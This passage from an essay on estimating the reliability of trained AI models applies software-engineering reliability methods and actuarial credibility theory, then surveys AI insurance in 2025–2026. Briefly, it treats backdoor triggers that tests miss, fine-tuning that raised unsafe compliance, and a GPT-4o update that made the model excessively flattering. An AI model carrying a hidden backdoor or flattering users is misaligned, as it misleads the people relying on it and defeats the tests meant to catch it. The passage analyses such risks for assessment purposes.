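Both methods also depend on statistics. We call the witness in the blue bus case 70% reliable because about 70 in 100 such identifications are correct, and the miss rate of an examination, like that of Kaur's hypothetical campaign, has to be estimated from other networks. Thomson accepts that statistics may underlie all evidence, since they can show how confident we should be that a causal connection exists. If an examination sometimes misses flaws, we should therefore use its result to adjust the base rate rather than replace it.

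## How software engineers assess the reliability of one program

A regulator will often have some evidence about the class of networks to which a network belongs and some from the network itself. Engineers who assess software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have worked with the same mix of evidence since the 1980s. They have developed a mathematical model of the programs that a development process might have produced, and a cautious way to combine confidence in the process with tests of the program it did produce.

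### Parts that wear out and faults in a design

A manufacturer of electrical relays can find out how long they last by running a few hundred until they break. The test destroys the relays, so the manufacturer can test only a sample. Relays fail at different times because of small differences in materials and use, so a random sample shows how the rest of the batch is likely to behave.

Neither reason for sampling applies to software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that programs do not wear out or break. A program is therefore as good after testing as before. Its faults are present from the start, and it seems to fail at random only because nobody can predict which inputs it will receive. Copies of a program share its faults, so 10,000 copies count as one specimen in a study of design faults, although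 together they can run test inputs 10,000 times as fast as one copy.

Spare copies give no protection against design faults either. *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) explains that whatever makes one copy fail tends to make the others fail too, possibly with the same wrong answer. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) rejects the suggestion that engineers can avoid the problem by building an equally complex system in hardware, because physical devices can also have design faults.

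### A population of programs

If copies of a program don't help, several teams could each write their own version. In N-version programming, a system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The idea dates from the 1970s, but paying several teams was expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply.

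The benefit depends on how often the versions fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, answered this with a model in which developing a program means drawing one at random from all the programs that someone could write to the same specification. Let v(π, x) be 1 if program π fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds, and let Q(x) be the probability that x occurs in use. We can average v over inputs or over programs:

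failure probability of program π = Σ v(π, x) Q(x), summed over inputs

θ(x) = the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on input x

Averaging θ(x) over inputs gives E[θ], the average failure probability of all the programs.

Now suppose that two teams work independently and their programs receive the same input.

1. For a given input x, the programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
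2. For a random input, both fail with probability E[θ²].
3. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If the programs failed independently on random inputs, the probability that both fail would be only E[θ]². The extra term, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

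Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with an invented population of programs in which 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes at most 10% of programs to fail. The programs' average failure probability is about 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 4 times in 100 million. In this population they fail together about 6 times in a million, or 145 times as often. A system that decides by majority vote would need 17 programs to get its failure probability below 1 in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

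The model applies directly to training runs.

| Software development | Training |
|---|---|
| Development process | Training procedure |
| One program | The model from one run |
| Failure probability of one program | Model risk, R(f) |
| θ(x) | Share of runs whose model fails on input x |
| E[θ] | Procedure risk, R(A) |
| Var(θ) | How much that share differs between inputs |

For example, in Jordan's experiment with 60,000 image classifiers, the share of networks that misclassified a given image was an estimate of θ for that image.

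Var(θ) is easy to confuse with Var(R(f)), the variance of model risk between training runs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that choosing an input and choosing a program play exactly dual roles in their probability model. We can therefore repeat the derivation with one trained model and two random inputs. The trained model fails on both inputs with probability R(A)² + Var(R(f)), where Var(R(f)) measures how far a single model's risk may be from the average.

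The two variances can be very different. In the earlier example of procedures A and B, suppose that all of A's models fail on the same inputs.

| Procedure | Two models both fail on one input | One model fails on two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A, with the same faults in every model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| B | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

A second model is useless as a check on the first under A, but an excellent one under B. Testing one model is enough to learn the risk of all of them under A, whereas under B no model that the procedure produces has the average risk.

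### When the draws are not independent

Separate teams are never completely isolated. Salako and Strigini note that programmers often have similar educations and use the same reference books, and that a correction to the specification reaches every team. The training runs in most seed experiments similarly share a dataset. If θ_D(x) is the chance of failure on x for runs that use dataset D, two such runs both fail on x with probability

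θ(x)² + Var(θ_D(x))

where the variance is over the datasets that the developer might have drawn. Sharing data therefore adds to the dependence that hard inputs already create. But contact between teams can also help. Correcting an ambiguous specification removes a likely cause of faults from every version, and Salako and Strigini argue that complete isolation may not always be the best policy.

Developers can also deliberately use a different method for each program. If programs from process A fail on input x with probability θ_A(x), and programs from process B with probability θ_B(x), then one program from each will fail together on a random input with probability E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). If inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently. In a nuclear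 reactor protection project described in Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), a fault in one program could only turn an output wrongly to 1 and a fault in the other could only turn it wrongly to 0, so the two faults never caused a failure on the same input.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed for each program because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

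Knight and Leveson then ran each program on the same million random inputs and compared its output with that of a separately tested reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others failed between 2 and 9,656 times.

| Failures in a million tests | Programs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1–99 | 8 |
| 100–999 | 9 |
| 1,000–2,999 | 3 |
| 9,656 | 1 |

The average was about 700 failures, or 0.07% of tests, but the median was only 97. The worst program accounted for half of all the failures, and 21 of the 27 programs failed less often than average. Using the average to predict the worst program's failure rate would have underestimated it by a factor of 14. A thousand tests of that program alone would typically have produced about ten failures, enough to correct the estimate.

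More than one program failed on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. We calculate from the published counts that two programs picked at random from the 27 failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while E[θ]² is about half an input in a million. The variance term therefore accounts for nearly all of the joint failures.

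Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles rather than the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing only for an angle of zero, although an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes.

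Critics objected that students were not representative of professional programmers. Bishop also suggests that the task may have been close to a worst case, because its logic hides many errors until a particular kind of input exposes several at once. Later experiments also found dependent failures. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs, a majority vote among three reduced the average failure rate by a factor of only four. In a later flight-control experiment, where programs were tested more thoroughly before being accepted, the factor was about thirteen.

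Testing changes the population of programs as well as the individual programs. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, show that if testers recognise every failure and repair it perfectly, θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, cannot rise. But it may fall by different amounts for different inputs, so its variance across inputs can increase or decrease. If a developer uses the same tests to find and repair faults in every model, the remaining failures may be concentrated on the inputs those tests omit.

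### Precise about 27 programs, vague about the rest

Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, used the same data to ask how precisely such an experiment measures small failure probabilities. They estimated the 27 programs' average failure probability at 0.0007, with a standard error of 0.000006. They stress that this precision applies to the given programs, not to a population of programmers. The experiment used a large sample of inputs, one million, but only a small sample of programs.

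They also report a quantity τ, equal to 0.0062, and mistakenly interpret it as the effect of repeating the experiment with different programmers. By their own definition, τ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the share of the 27 programs that fail on each input. It is large compared with the average share because most inputs cause no failures and a few cause several.

The failure counts of the individual programs give a better estimate. Their failure probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.0019, less than a third of τ. If another 27 programmers repeated the experiment, the average failure probability of their programs would typically differ from the population average by about 0.0019/√27, or 0.00036. This is nearly 60 times the error due to the limited number of test inputs, and about half the average. The estimate is still rough because it depends heavily on the one program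 with 9,656 failures.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who trains 27 networks and tests each one a million times. The tests would measure each network's risk precisely but the average, R(A), poorly. The developer could choose one of the 27 to deploy and would not need R(A) to assess its ordinary failures. Failures too rare to appear in a million tests would require other evidence.

### Very low failure rates

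Some safety requirements are far too strict for a million tests to verify. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

They calculated what a period without failures tells an observer who has no prior knowledge of the failure rate. After t₀ clean hours, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is

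t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have survived a billion. An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with strong confidence in the program, which must come from other evidence.

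Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 1 in a billion. Its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one system, 114,000 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten, because each would be an expensive flight computer. Copies of a neural network need only computing power, and a million of them would run for a total of 10 billion hours in 14 months. The testers would then need 10 billion hours of realistic inputs and a way to recognise every wrong output.

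Finding and repairing faults makes a program more reliable, but each further improvement takes longer because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time to failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times the new, longer average. In some large systems, a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

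Repairs can also introduce new faults, and to be sure that one has not, testers must run the repaired program for a long time without failures. Further training of a network can likewise change behaviour that the developer did not intend to change. For instance, Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models fulfil more unsafe requests.

Testing can support more modest requirements. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor may never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the earlier rule for clean tests, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. A plant that needs greater safety must get it from separate protective systems.

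Some engineers have adapted this kind of assessment to neural networks. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues estimate the probability that a trained classifier gets a random input wrong. They combine the network's error rate in small regions of similar inputs with an estimate of how often inputs fall in each region during use. Both quantities describe this particular network and its conditions of use, so the calculation doesn't depend on a population of training runs. However, it requires a good description of the inputs the network receives in use, including rare ones.

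### What a good development record adds

A developer might hope to fill the gap with its record of past successes. Suppose that each product of a development process independently meets some very strict requirement with the same unknown probability. Starting from ignorance of that probability, after n successes in n attempts an observer should expect the next product to succeed with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

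Ten successes give 92%, and 98 successes give 99%. Littlewood and Strigini think even these figures are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

The formula also assumes that the observer knows which earlier products succeeded. A million tests without a failure cannot show that a product met a requirement of one failure in a billion demands. The formula gives 90% for a developer whose eight earlier networks are known to be sound, so a developer whose eight networks only seem sound has a weaker case.

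### Combining confidence with clean tests

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no faults, and the program then handles 1,000 demands without failing. Bayes' rule can combine that confidence with the test record, but it normally requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior they can defend, here the 90%, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about the rest.

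Let p be the program's unknown failure probability per demand. If the demands are independent and representative of use, the expected value of p after n clean demands is

E[p | n clean demands] = E[p(1 − p)ⁿ] / E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

where the averages on the right are over the prior. Let c be the prior probability that p = 0. We want the arrangement of the remaining probability, 1 − c, that makes the result as large as possible.

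1. A very high failure rate does little to raise the result, because a program with that rate would almost certainly have failed a test. A very low rate does little because such a program rarely fails. The worst value lies in between.
2. The expected value is greater than some number S exactly when the prior average of (p − S)(1 − p)ⁿ is greater than zero. To make this average as large as possible, we put all the remaining probability at the single value of p where the expression is largest. Call it z.
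3. The expected failure probability can then be at most

(1 − c) z (1 − z)ⁿ / (c + (1 − c)(1 − z)ⁿ)

for the value of z that makes the fraction largest.

For c = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the worst value of z is about 0.00104, or one failure in 960 demands. A program that fails this often has a 35% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Passing them therefore lowers the probability that the program is faulty from 10% to (0.1 × 0.35)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.35), or about 3.8%. Multiplying 3.8% by 0.00104 gives an expected failure probability of about 4 in 100,000.

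By comparison, an assessor who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would have an expected failure probability of about 100 in 100,000 after the same tests. The 90% confidence therefore lowers the figure by a factor of 25.

The result is an average over two possibilities, like the average risk of procedure B. Suppose copies of the program handle a million demands in use. In the worst case the assessor allowed for, the expected number of failures is 39, which is the average of a 96% chance of no failures and a 4% chance of about 1,040.

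### How much depends on the 90%

The next table gives the worst-case expected number of failures in 100,000 demands for different degrees of initial confidence.

| Initial confidence that the program has no faults | After 1,000 clean demands | After 10,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| 99% | 0.37 | 0.037 |

An assessor who claims 90% initial confidence when only 50% is justified will make the program seem seven times as safe as it should. Raising that confidence from 90% to 99% improves the result about as much as running ten times as many clean tests. Writing 99% in a report is much easier than running another 9,000 tests, so a regulator should examine the argument for the initial confidence at least as carefully as the test results.

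That argument usually relies on judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think expert judgement will inevitably continue to play an important role. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* instead proposes using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an official standard that gives no guidance on methods for inferring reliability from how a program was made, on the grounds that their results did not deserve confidence.

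An assessor who won't say that a program may be perfect can make a weaker claim, such as 90% confidence that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case probability that the program fails on the next demand is then about 1.4 in 10,000. However many more tests the program passes, this figure never falls below 1 in 10,000, because the assessor has given no reason to think that the failure rate is lower than that.

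This makes the method hard to apply to a network's ordinary errors, because nobody is 90% confident that a large language model never gives a wrong answer. But "no faults" can refer to one kind of failure, such as behaviour triggered by a backdoor. If a developer controlled its data carefully and found no sign of tampering, it might be reasonable to be 90% confident that the network has no backdoor.

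Clean tests would add nothing to that confidence if they never contained the trigger, as with procedure C. If the trigger appeared in 1 in 100 real inputs, the expected failure probability would stay at 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, which is 25 times the figure calculated as the worst case. That calculation used a conservative prior, but it is valid only if the tests represent real use.

The standard calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still obtain a conservative limit. This could help in assessing a network whose behaviour in one test predicts its behaviour in the next.

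### When a new version replaces an old one

Each time a system is updated, engineers have to judge how much of the old version's record still counts. Regulators often accept a comparison with an existing system. French railway law requires a change to leave a system at least as safe as before, and American rules for some medical devices require a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended conservative Bayesian inference to such cases.

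The assessor has some confidence that the old system is reliable and some confidence that the new one is no worse. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new system fails no more often. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case expected failure probability is about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that it is worse than the old one, and it might then fail on every demand. A modest number of tests without failures rules out a system that always fails.

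Littlewood and colleagues also calculated results for an assessor who is only 99% confident that the old system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. In the next table, the assessor is still 90% confident that the new system is no worse, and also has varying degrees of confidence that the old one never fails.

| Confidence that the old system never fails | New system after 1,000 clean demands | After 10,000 |
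|---|---|---|
| None | 104 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 36 in 100,000 | 3.7 in 100,000 |
| 95% | 6.1 in 100,000 | 0.61 in 100,000 |

In the first row, further tests soon stop helping because the assessor has no reason to think that either system is better than 1 in 1,000. Tests without failures can keep lowering the figure only if the assessor has confidence that the old system might be perfect and that the new one is no worse.

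Littlewood and colleagues proved that even when an assessor is certain a new system is no worse than the old one, it can be too optimistic to assume that the new system has the same range of possible failure rates. Suppose the old system has a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of failing on 1 demand in 10. If the new system had the same two possibilities, 1,000 demands without a failure would leave practically no doubt that it was perfect. But suppose the new system is perfect if the old one is, and otherwise fails on 1 demand in 1,000. It is then certainly no worse, but its lower failure rate makes a fault harder to detect, and a faulty version has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. After the new system passes, there is still a 27% chance that it is faulty, and its expected failure probability is 27 in 100,000.

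An assessor also cannot assume that each update improves reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe large systems that eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. They accept that a series of small changes can build trust, but only if engineers understand how the parts interact and leave each version in use long enough to collect a convincing record.

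A long record may be weak evidence about the latest version of a program if earlier versions produced most of it. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has covered 300 million miles under a series of software releases. The fleet's crash rate is an average over those releases, weighted by the miles driven under each.

Such an average could hide a bad release. If one release drove 10 million of the 300 million miles and crashed five times as often per mile as the others, it would raise the overall crash rate by only about 13%. Or if some serious kind of failure had never happened in the 300 million miles, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about one in 100 million miles, assuming the rate had stayed the same throughout. But if the latest release had driven only 10 million of those miles, its own record would support a limit of just one in 3.3 million. To claim a lower limit for that release,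 an assessor would need to know what had changed since the earlier ones, and why the change had not made this kind of failure more likely.

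## How insurers weigh a class against a single case

A driver with no accidents in three years may be careful or lucky, so car insurers combine the driver's own record with the record of similar drivers. Actuaries have a formula for how much weight to give each. The formula also works for training runs, but it estimates an average, and a safety case usually needs more than an average.

### Why an insurer need not know who will claim

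Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000 this year. An insurer can't tell which households will claim, but it can expect about 100 claims, with a standard deviation of about 10. Premiums of $100 per household would cover the average year. At $130, claims would exceed premiums in about 0.2% of years. With just 100 households, a $130 premium would fall short in 26% of years.

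The insurer therefore needs an accurate average and a large number of policies. It also needs the losses to be nearly independent. If N households have losses with variance σ², and any two of those losses have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is

σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ²

Selling more policies shrinks the first term but not the second. With a correlation of 0.01, the insurer's results are about as stable with 10,000 households as they would be with 99 independent ones.

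If an insurer charges everyone the class average, a rival can offer the safest customers a lower price, leaving the first insurer with the riskiest ones. Insurers therefore adjust each premium to reflect the customer's own record.

### Bühlmann's formula

The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published the standard method in 1967. It estimates a customer's average loss as

Z × (the customer's own record) + (1 − Z) × (the class mean)

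where Z, the credibility factor, is between 0 and 1. The best Z depends on three numbers: the number of observations n, the expected within-case variance v (how much one customer's results fluctuate by chance) and the variance between cases a (how much customers' true averages differ).

1. A customer's own record differs from their true average only by chance. The squared error is v/n on average.
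2. The class mean differs from the customer's true average because customers differ. The squared error is a on average.
3. The two errors are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error of the combined estimate is Z²v/n + (1 − Z)²a.
4. This is smallest when Zv/n = (1 − Z)a, which gives

Z = n/(n + K), where K = v/a

K is the number of observations at which the customer's record and the class mean get equal weight.

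### Credibility for training runs

When the class is a training procedure, each case is a training run and each observation is a test result. The class mean is R(A), and we want to estimate R(f), the failure probability of one network. If the loss is 0 or 1, a network's test results have variance R(f)(1 − R(f)). The average of this variance over runs is v = R(A) − R(A)² − a, where a is the variance of R(f) across runs.

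Suppose the mean failure probability is 0.001 and the standard deviation between runs is also 0.001. Then a is 0.000001, v is 0.000998 and K is 998. After 1,000 clean tests, Z is about 0.5 and the estimate falls to 0.0005. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on the differences between runs.

| Standard deviation between runs | K | Z after 1,000 tests | Estimate after no failures | Estimate after five failures |
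|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99,899 | 0.01 | 0.00099 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 998 | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.000009 | 0.0050 |

In the first row, the runs are so similar that even five failures look like chance, and the estimate stays close to the class mean. In the last row, the estimate depends almost entirely on the network's own record.

The formula also gives the right answers for the earlier procedures A and B. Procedure A's models are all alike, so a is zero and test results get no weight, however many there are. Procedure B's models either always fail or never fail, so v is zero and a single test gets all the weight.

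OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, an open actuarial textbook chapter, shows that the formula agrees exactly with Bayes' rule if failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The class record then acts like extra tests of this network. In the middle row, it is equivalent to 998 extra tests with about one failure.

K can differ greatly between two behaviours. Based on the between-run variance that Jordan measured, K would be about 480,000 test images for the accuracy of his image classifiers. For the rate at which the models of Chang and colleagues failed to refuse, K would be about 215 answers to randomly chosen prompts. A developer could therefore learn more about one image classifier's accuracy from its sister runs than from testing it on 10,000 images, but would learn more about a language model's refusals from a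 few hundred tests of that model than from its sister runs.

### Estimating how much runs differ

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use, and that the network is a random draw from its class, not one the developer selected for its score. It also needs a value for *a*, which takes several runs to estimate.

The usual method is to test each of several networks n times and compare their observed failure rates. Those rates would differ by luck even if the networks were identical, so the estimate subtracts the part due to luck:

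estimated a = (variance of the observed rates) − (estimated v)/n

OpenActTexts points out that the result can be negative when chance variation is much larger than the real differences, and the method then gives no usable K. A developer with only one full-scale run can't do the calculation at all, because a variance can't be estimated from one failure rate.

Even a few dozen cases may be too few to estimate K reliably. For the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, K is about 200 tests, but without the worst program it is about 1,170. If another such program passed 1,000 tests without a failure, its estimated failure rate would be 12 in 100,000 with the first K and 19 in 100,000 with the second. The second estimate is higher because the remaining programs are more alike, so the new program's own record gets less weight.

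### A good average and a rare disaster

Bühlmann's formula uses only the mean and variance of the class, and very different classes can share both. In each of the following examples, the mean and standard deviation are both about 0.001.

| Class of training runs | Formula after 1,000 clean tests | Correct Bayesian answer |
|---|---|---|
| Half never fail, half fail on 2 demands in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00024 |
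| 99% fail on 9 demands in 10,000, 1% on 109 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |

In the second class, the clean tests rule out the bad 1% but give little evidence about the rest, so the formula makes the network look almost twice as safe as it is. An insurer with thousands of policies can tolerate such errors because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but a safety case for one network has no other estimates to offset the error. The conservative Bayesian method that software engineers use guards against this by assuming the worst about whatever the assessor does not know.

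The error is larger for procedure C, where one model in 1,000 has a fault that shows only on inputs missing from the tests. If those inputs make up 1% of real use, K is about 99, and the formula gives 1,000 clean tests a weight of 91%. This cuts the estimated failure probability from 1 in 100,000 to less than 1 in a million. The correct figure is still 1 in 100,000, because the tests could not have revealed the fault.

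Rare disasters can also be missing from the class record. Suppose one network in a million causes $1 billion of damage and the others cause none. The average loss is $1,000 per network, but the records of 1,000 networks would almost certainly contain no losses at all. An actuary working from those records would estimate zero for both the class mean and the variance between cases.

### Ten thousand users of one model

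Suppose every model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that will cost each of its users $10,000 this year. An insurer covers 10,000 users. Each user might have a different model, with independent flaws, or they might all share one model, or they might be divided among ten.

| | 10,000 models | Ten models | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 100 | 316 |
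| Chance of no claims | 0.005% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Chance of more than 30 claims | Below 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Claims if one flaw occurs | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The expected cost is $10 per user in every column. If the insurer charges $20, it collects $200,000, which covers 20 claims. With independent models, the premiums are enough in more than 99.8% of years. With one model, they are more than enough in 999 years out of 1,000, but in the other year the insurer owes $100 million, or 500 years of premiums. Another 10,000 users of the same model would double the amount owed.

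Users of one model can still share the cost of its ordinary errors. If the insurer knew that a model failed on exactly 1 demand in 1,000, and 10,000 users made one demand each, the number of failures would have a standard deviation of about 3, as it would with separate models. But nobody knows R(f) exactly, and every user depends on the same unknown number. If R(f) varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.001, the standard deviation of the number of failures rises to 10.5.

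Real users are closer to the last two columns than to the first. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. The report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, and its co-authors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its example of a shared fault is a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering until the company withdrew it about a week later. A cloud outage, a trick that gets past the safeguards of many models, or a court ruling that makes every developer liable could also cause many losses at once.

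Trout and colleagues mention two things that limit the damage: each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps less with a hidden flaw than with an outage, because developers who haven't noticed the flaw don't know to switch.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges AI risks against six conditions for insurability, one of which is that losses are independent. It concludes that dependence on a few models is the clearest case of a new problem for insurers, while many other AI risks resemble older ones. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argues that insurers could absorb one very large loss but cannot easily price a provider's mistake that hits many customers at once.

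### Staying solvent and preventing harm

Suppose a solvency rule requires an insurer to hold enough money to pay claims in all but the worst 1 year in 200. In the example above, the insurer would need enough for 19 claims if the users had independent models and 1,000 claims if they shared ten. If they all shared one model, it would not need to hold any money for claims, because a flaw is expected in only 1 year in 1,000. The rule would not cover the possibility of all 10,000 users suffering a loss together.

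A stricter rule would close that gap, but the insurer would still be protecting its ability to pay. A policy with a $50 million limit costs the insurer the same whether the network does $50 million of damage or $5 billion. The insurer can also protect itself by excluding a risk, which does not reduce the danger. And no payment can repair some harms, such as deaths.

Insurers sometimes reduce harm, because accidents cost them money. Trout and colleagues describe how American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims data, used it to work out safer practices, and rewarded doctors who adopted them with premiums 15–25% lower. The death rate fell from about 1 patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to a tenth of that by the 1990s, and the project is widely credited with a large part of the fall. But the same report cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders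 hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Whether an insurer's interests match the public's depends on who pays for the harm.

### Exclusions and new cover in 2025 and 2026

Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers had collected no premium for that risk and often could not tell how much of it they held. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey of businesses, only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

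Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wordings, issued exclusion forms in January 2026. Insurers had asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. It applies to commercial general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims by other people.

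W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that by July more insurers were applying to state regulators to use Verisk's forms (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies and that most brokers' clients had not checked their cover.

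A smaller group of insurers offers cover that names AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions. They relied mainly on insurers' public statements, which may differ from what a policy would pay.

- Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018.
- Armilla launched liability cover backed by Lloyd's insurers in April 2025, with an emphasis on false outputs.
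- Coalition covers the response to deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks.
- Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC focus on intellectual property and technology errors.

The largest limits on stand-alone policies are about $50 million, which Trout and colleagues consider 10 to 100 times too low for the biggest deployments. They think cover could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They also describe a scenario in which an AI disaster causes $100 billion of direct damage and then costs the American economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover.

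Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings exaggerated because it would profit from a larger market for AI insurance. The $100 billion figure is a scenario, not a forecast. The objection applies less to the concern about shared models, which Leung and colleagues also single out and which follows from the arithmetic of correlated losses.

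### What underwriters ask to see

Insurers have little class-level data on AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only use AI barely appear. The data also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the worst incidents became more serious. An average over those years would overstate how often today's systems fail and could understate how much a failure costs.

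They therefore recommend pricing each system largely on its own tests. Their formula multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and by the amount of use, then adjusts for the system's design, the sector and the risk of simultaneous losses. Suppose an agent makes a $2,000 mistake on 1 task in 10,000 and performs a million tasks a year. The expected loss is $200,000, and a profit margin of 20% brings the premium to $250,000 before adjustments.

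The questions for an applicant are mostly about the particular system:

- whether it deals with customers, and whether it recommends actions or carries them out
- how much people supervise it, and who in the organisation is responsible for its risks
- what safeguards and access controls it has
- what its test results and incident logs show

Underwriters may also want realistic trials of the system in its intended job, attempts by specialists to break it, and tests that deliberately cause a fault in one part to see whether the rest still works. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that standard benchmarks fall short of what insurers need, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

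Insurers have used inspection before to make up for limited past data. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers, who employed their own engineers, expected about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years. Their estimate was the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000.

In Bühlmann's terms, these underwriters give nearly all the weight to the system's own record, because they have no stable class to compare it with. But their tests cover one customer's use of a model and are unlikely to reveal a rare flaw in the model itself, which every other customer would share. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now, so a business's insurance for its AI agent could leave such a flaw uncovered.

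## The argument a safety case would need

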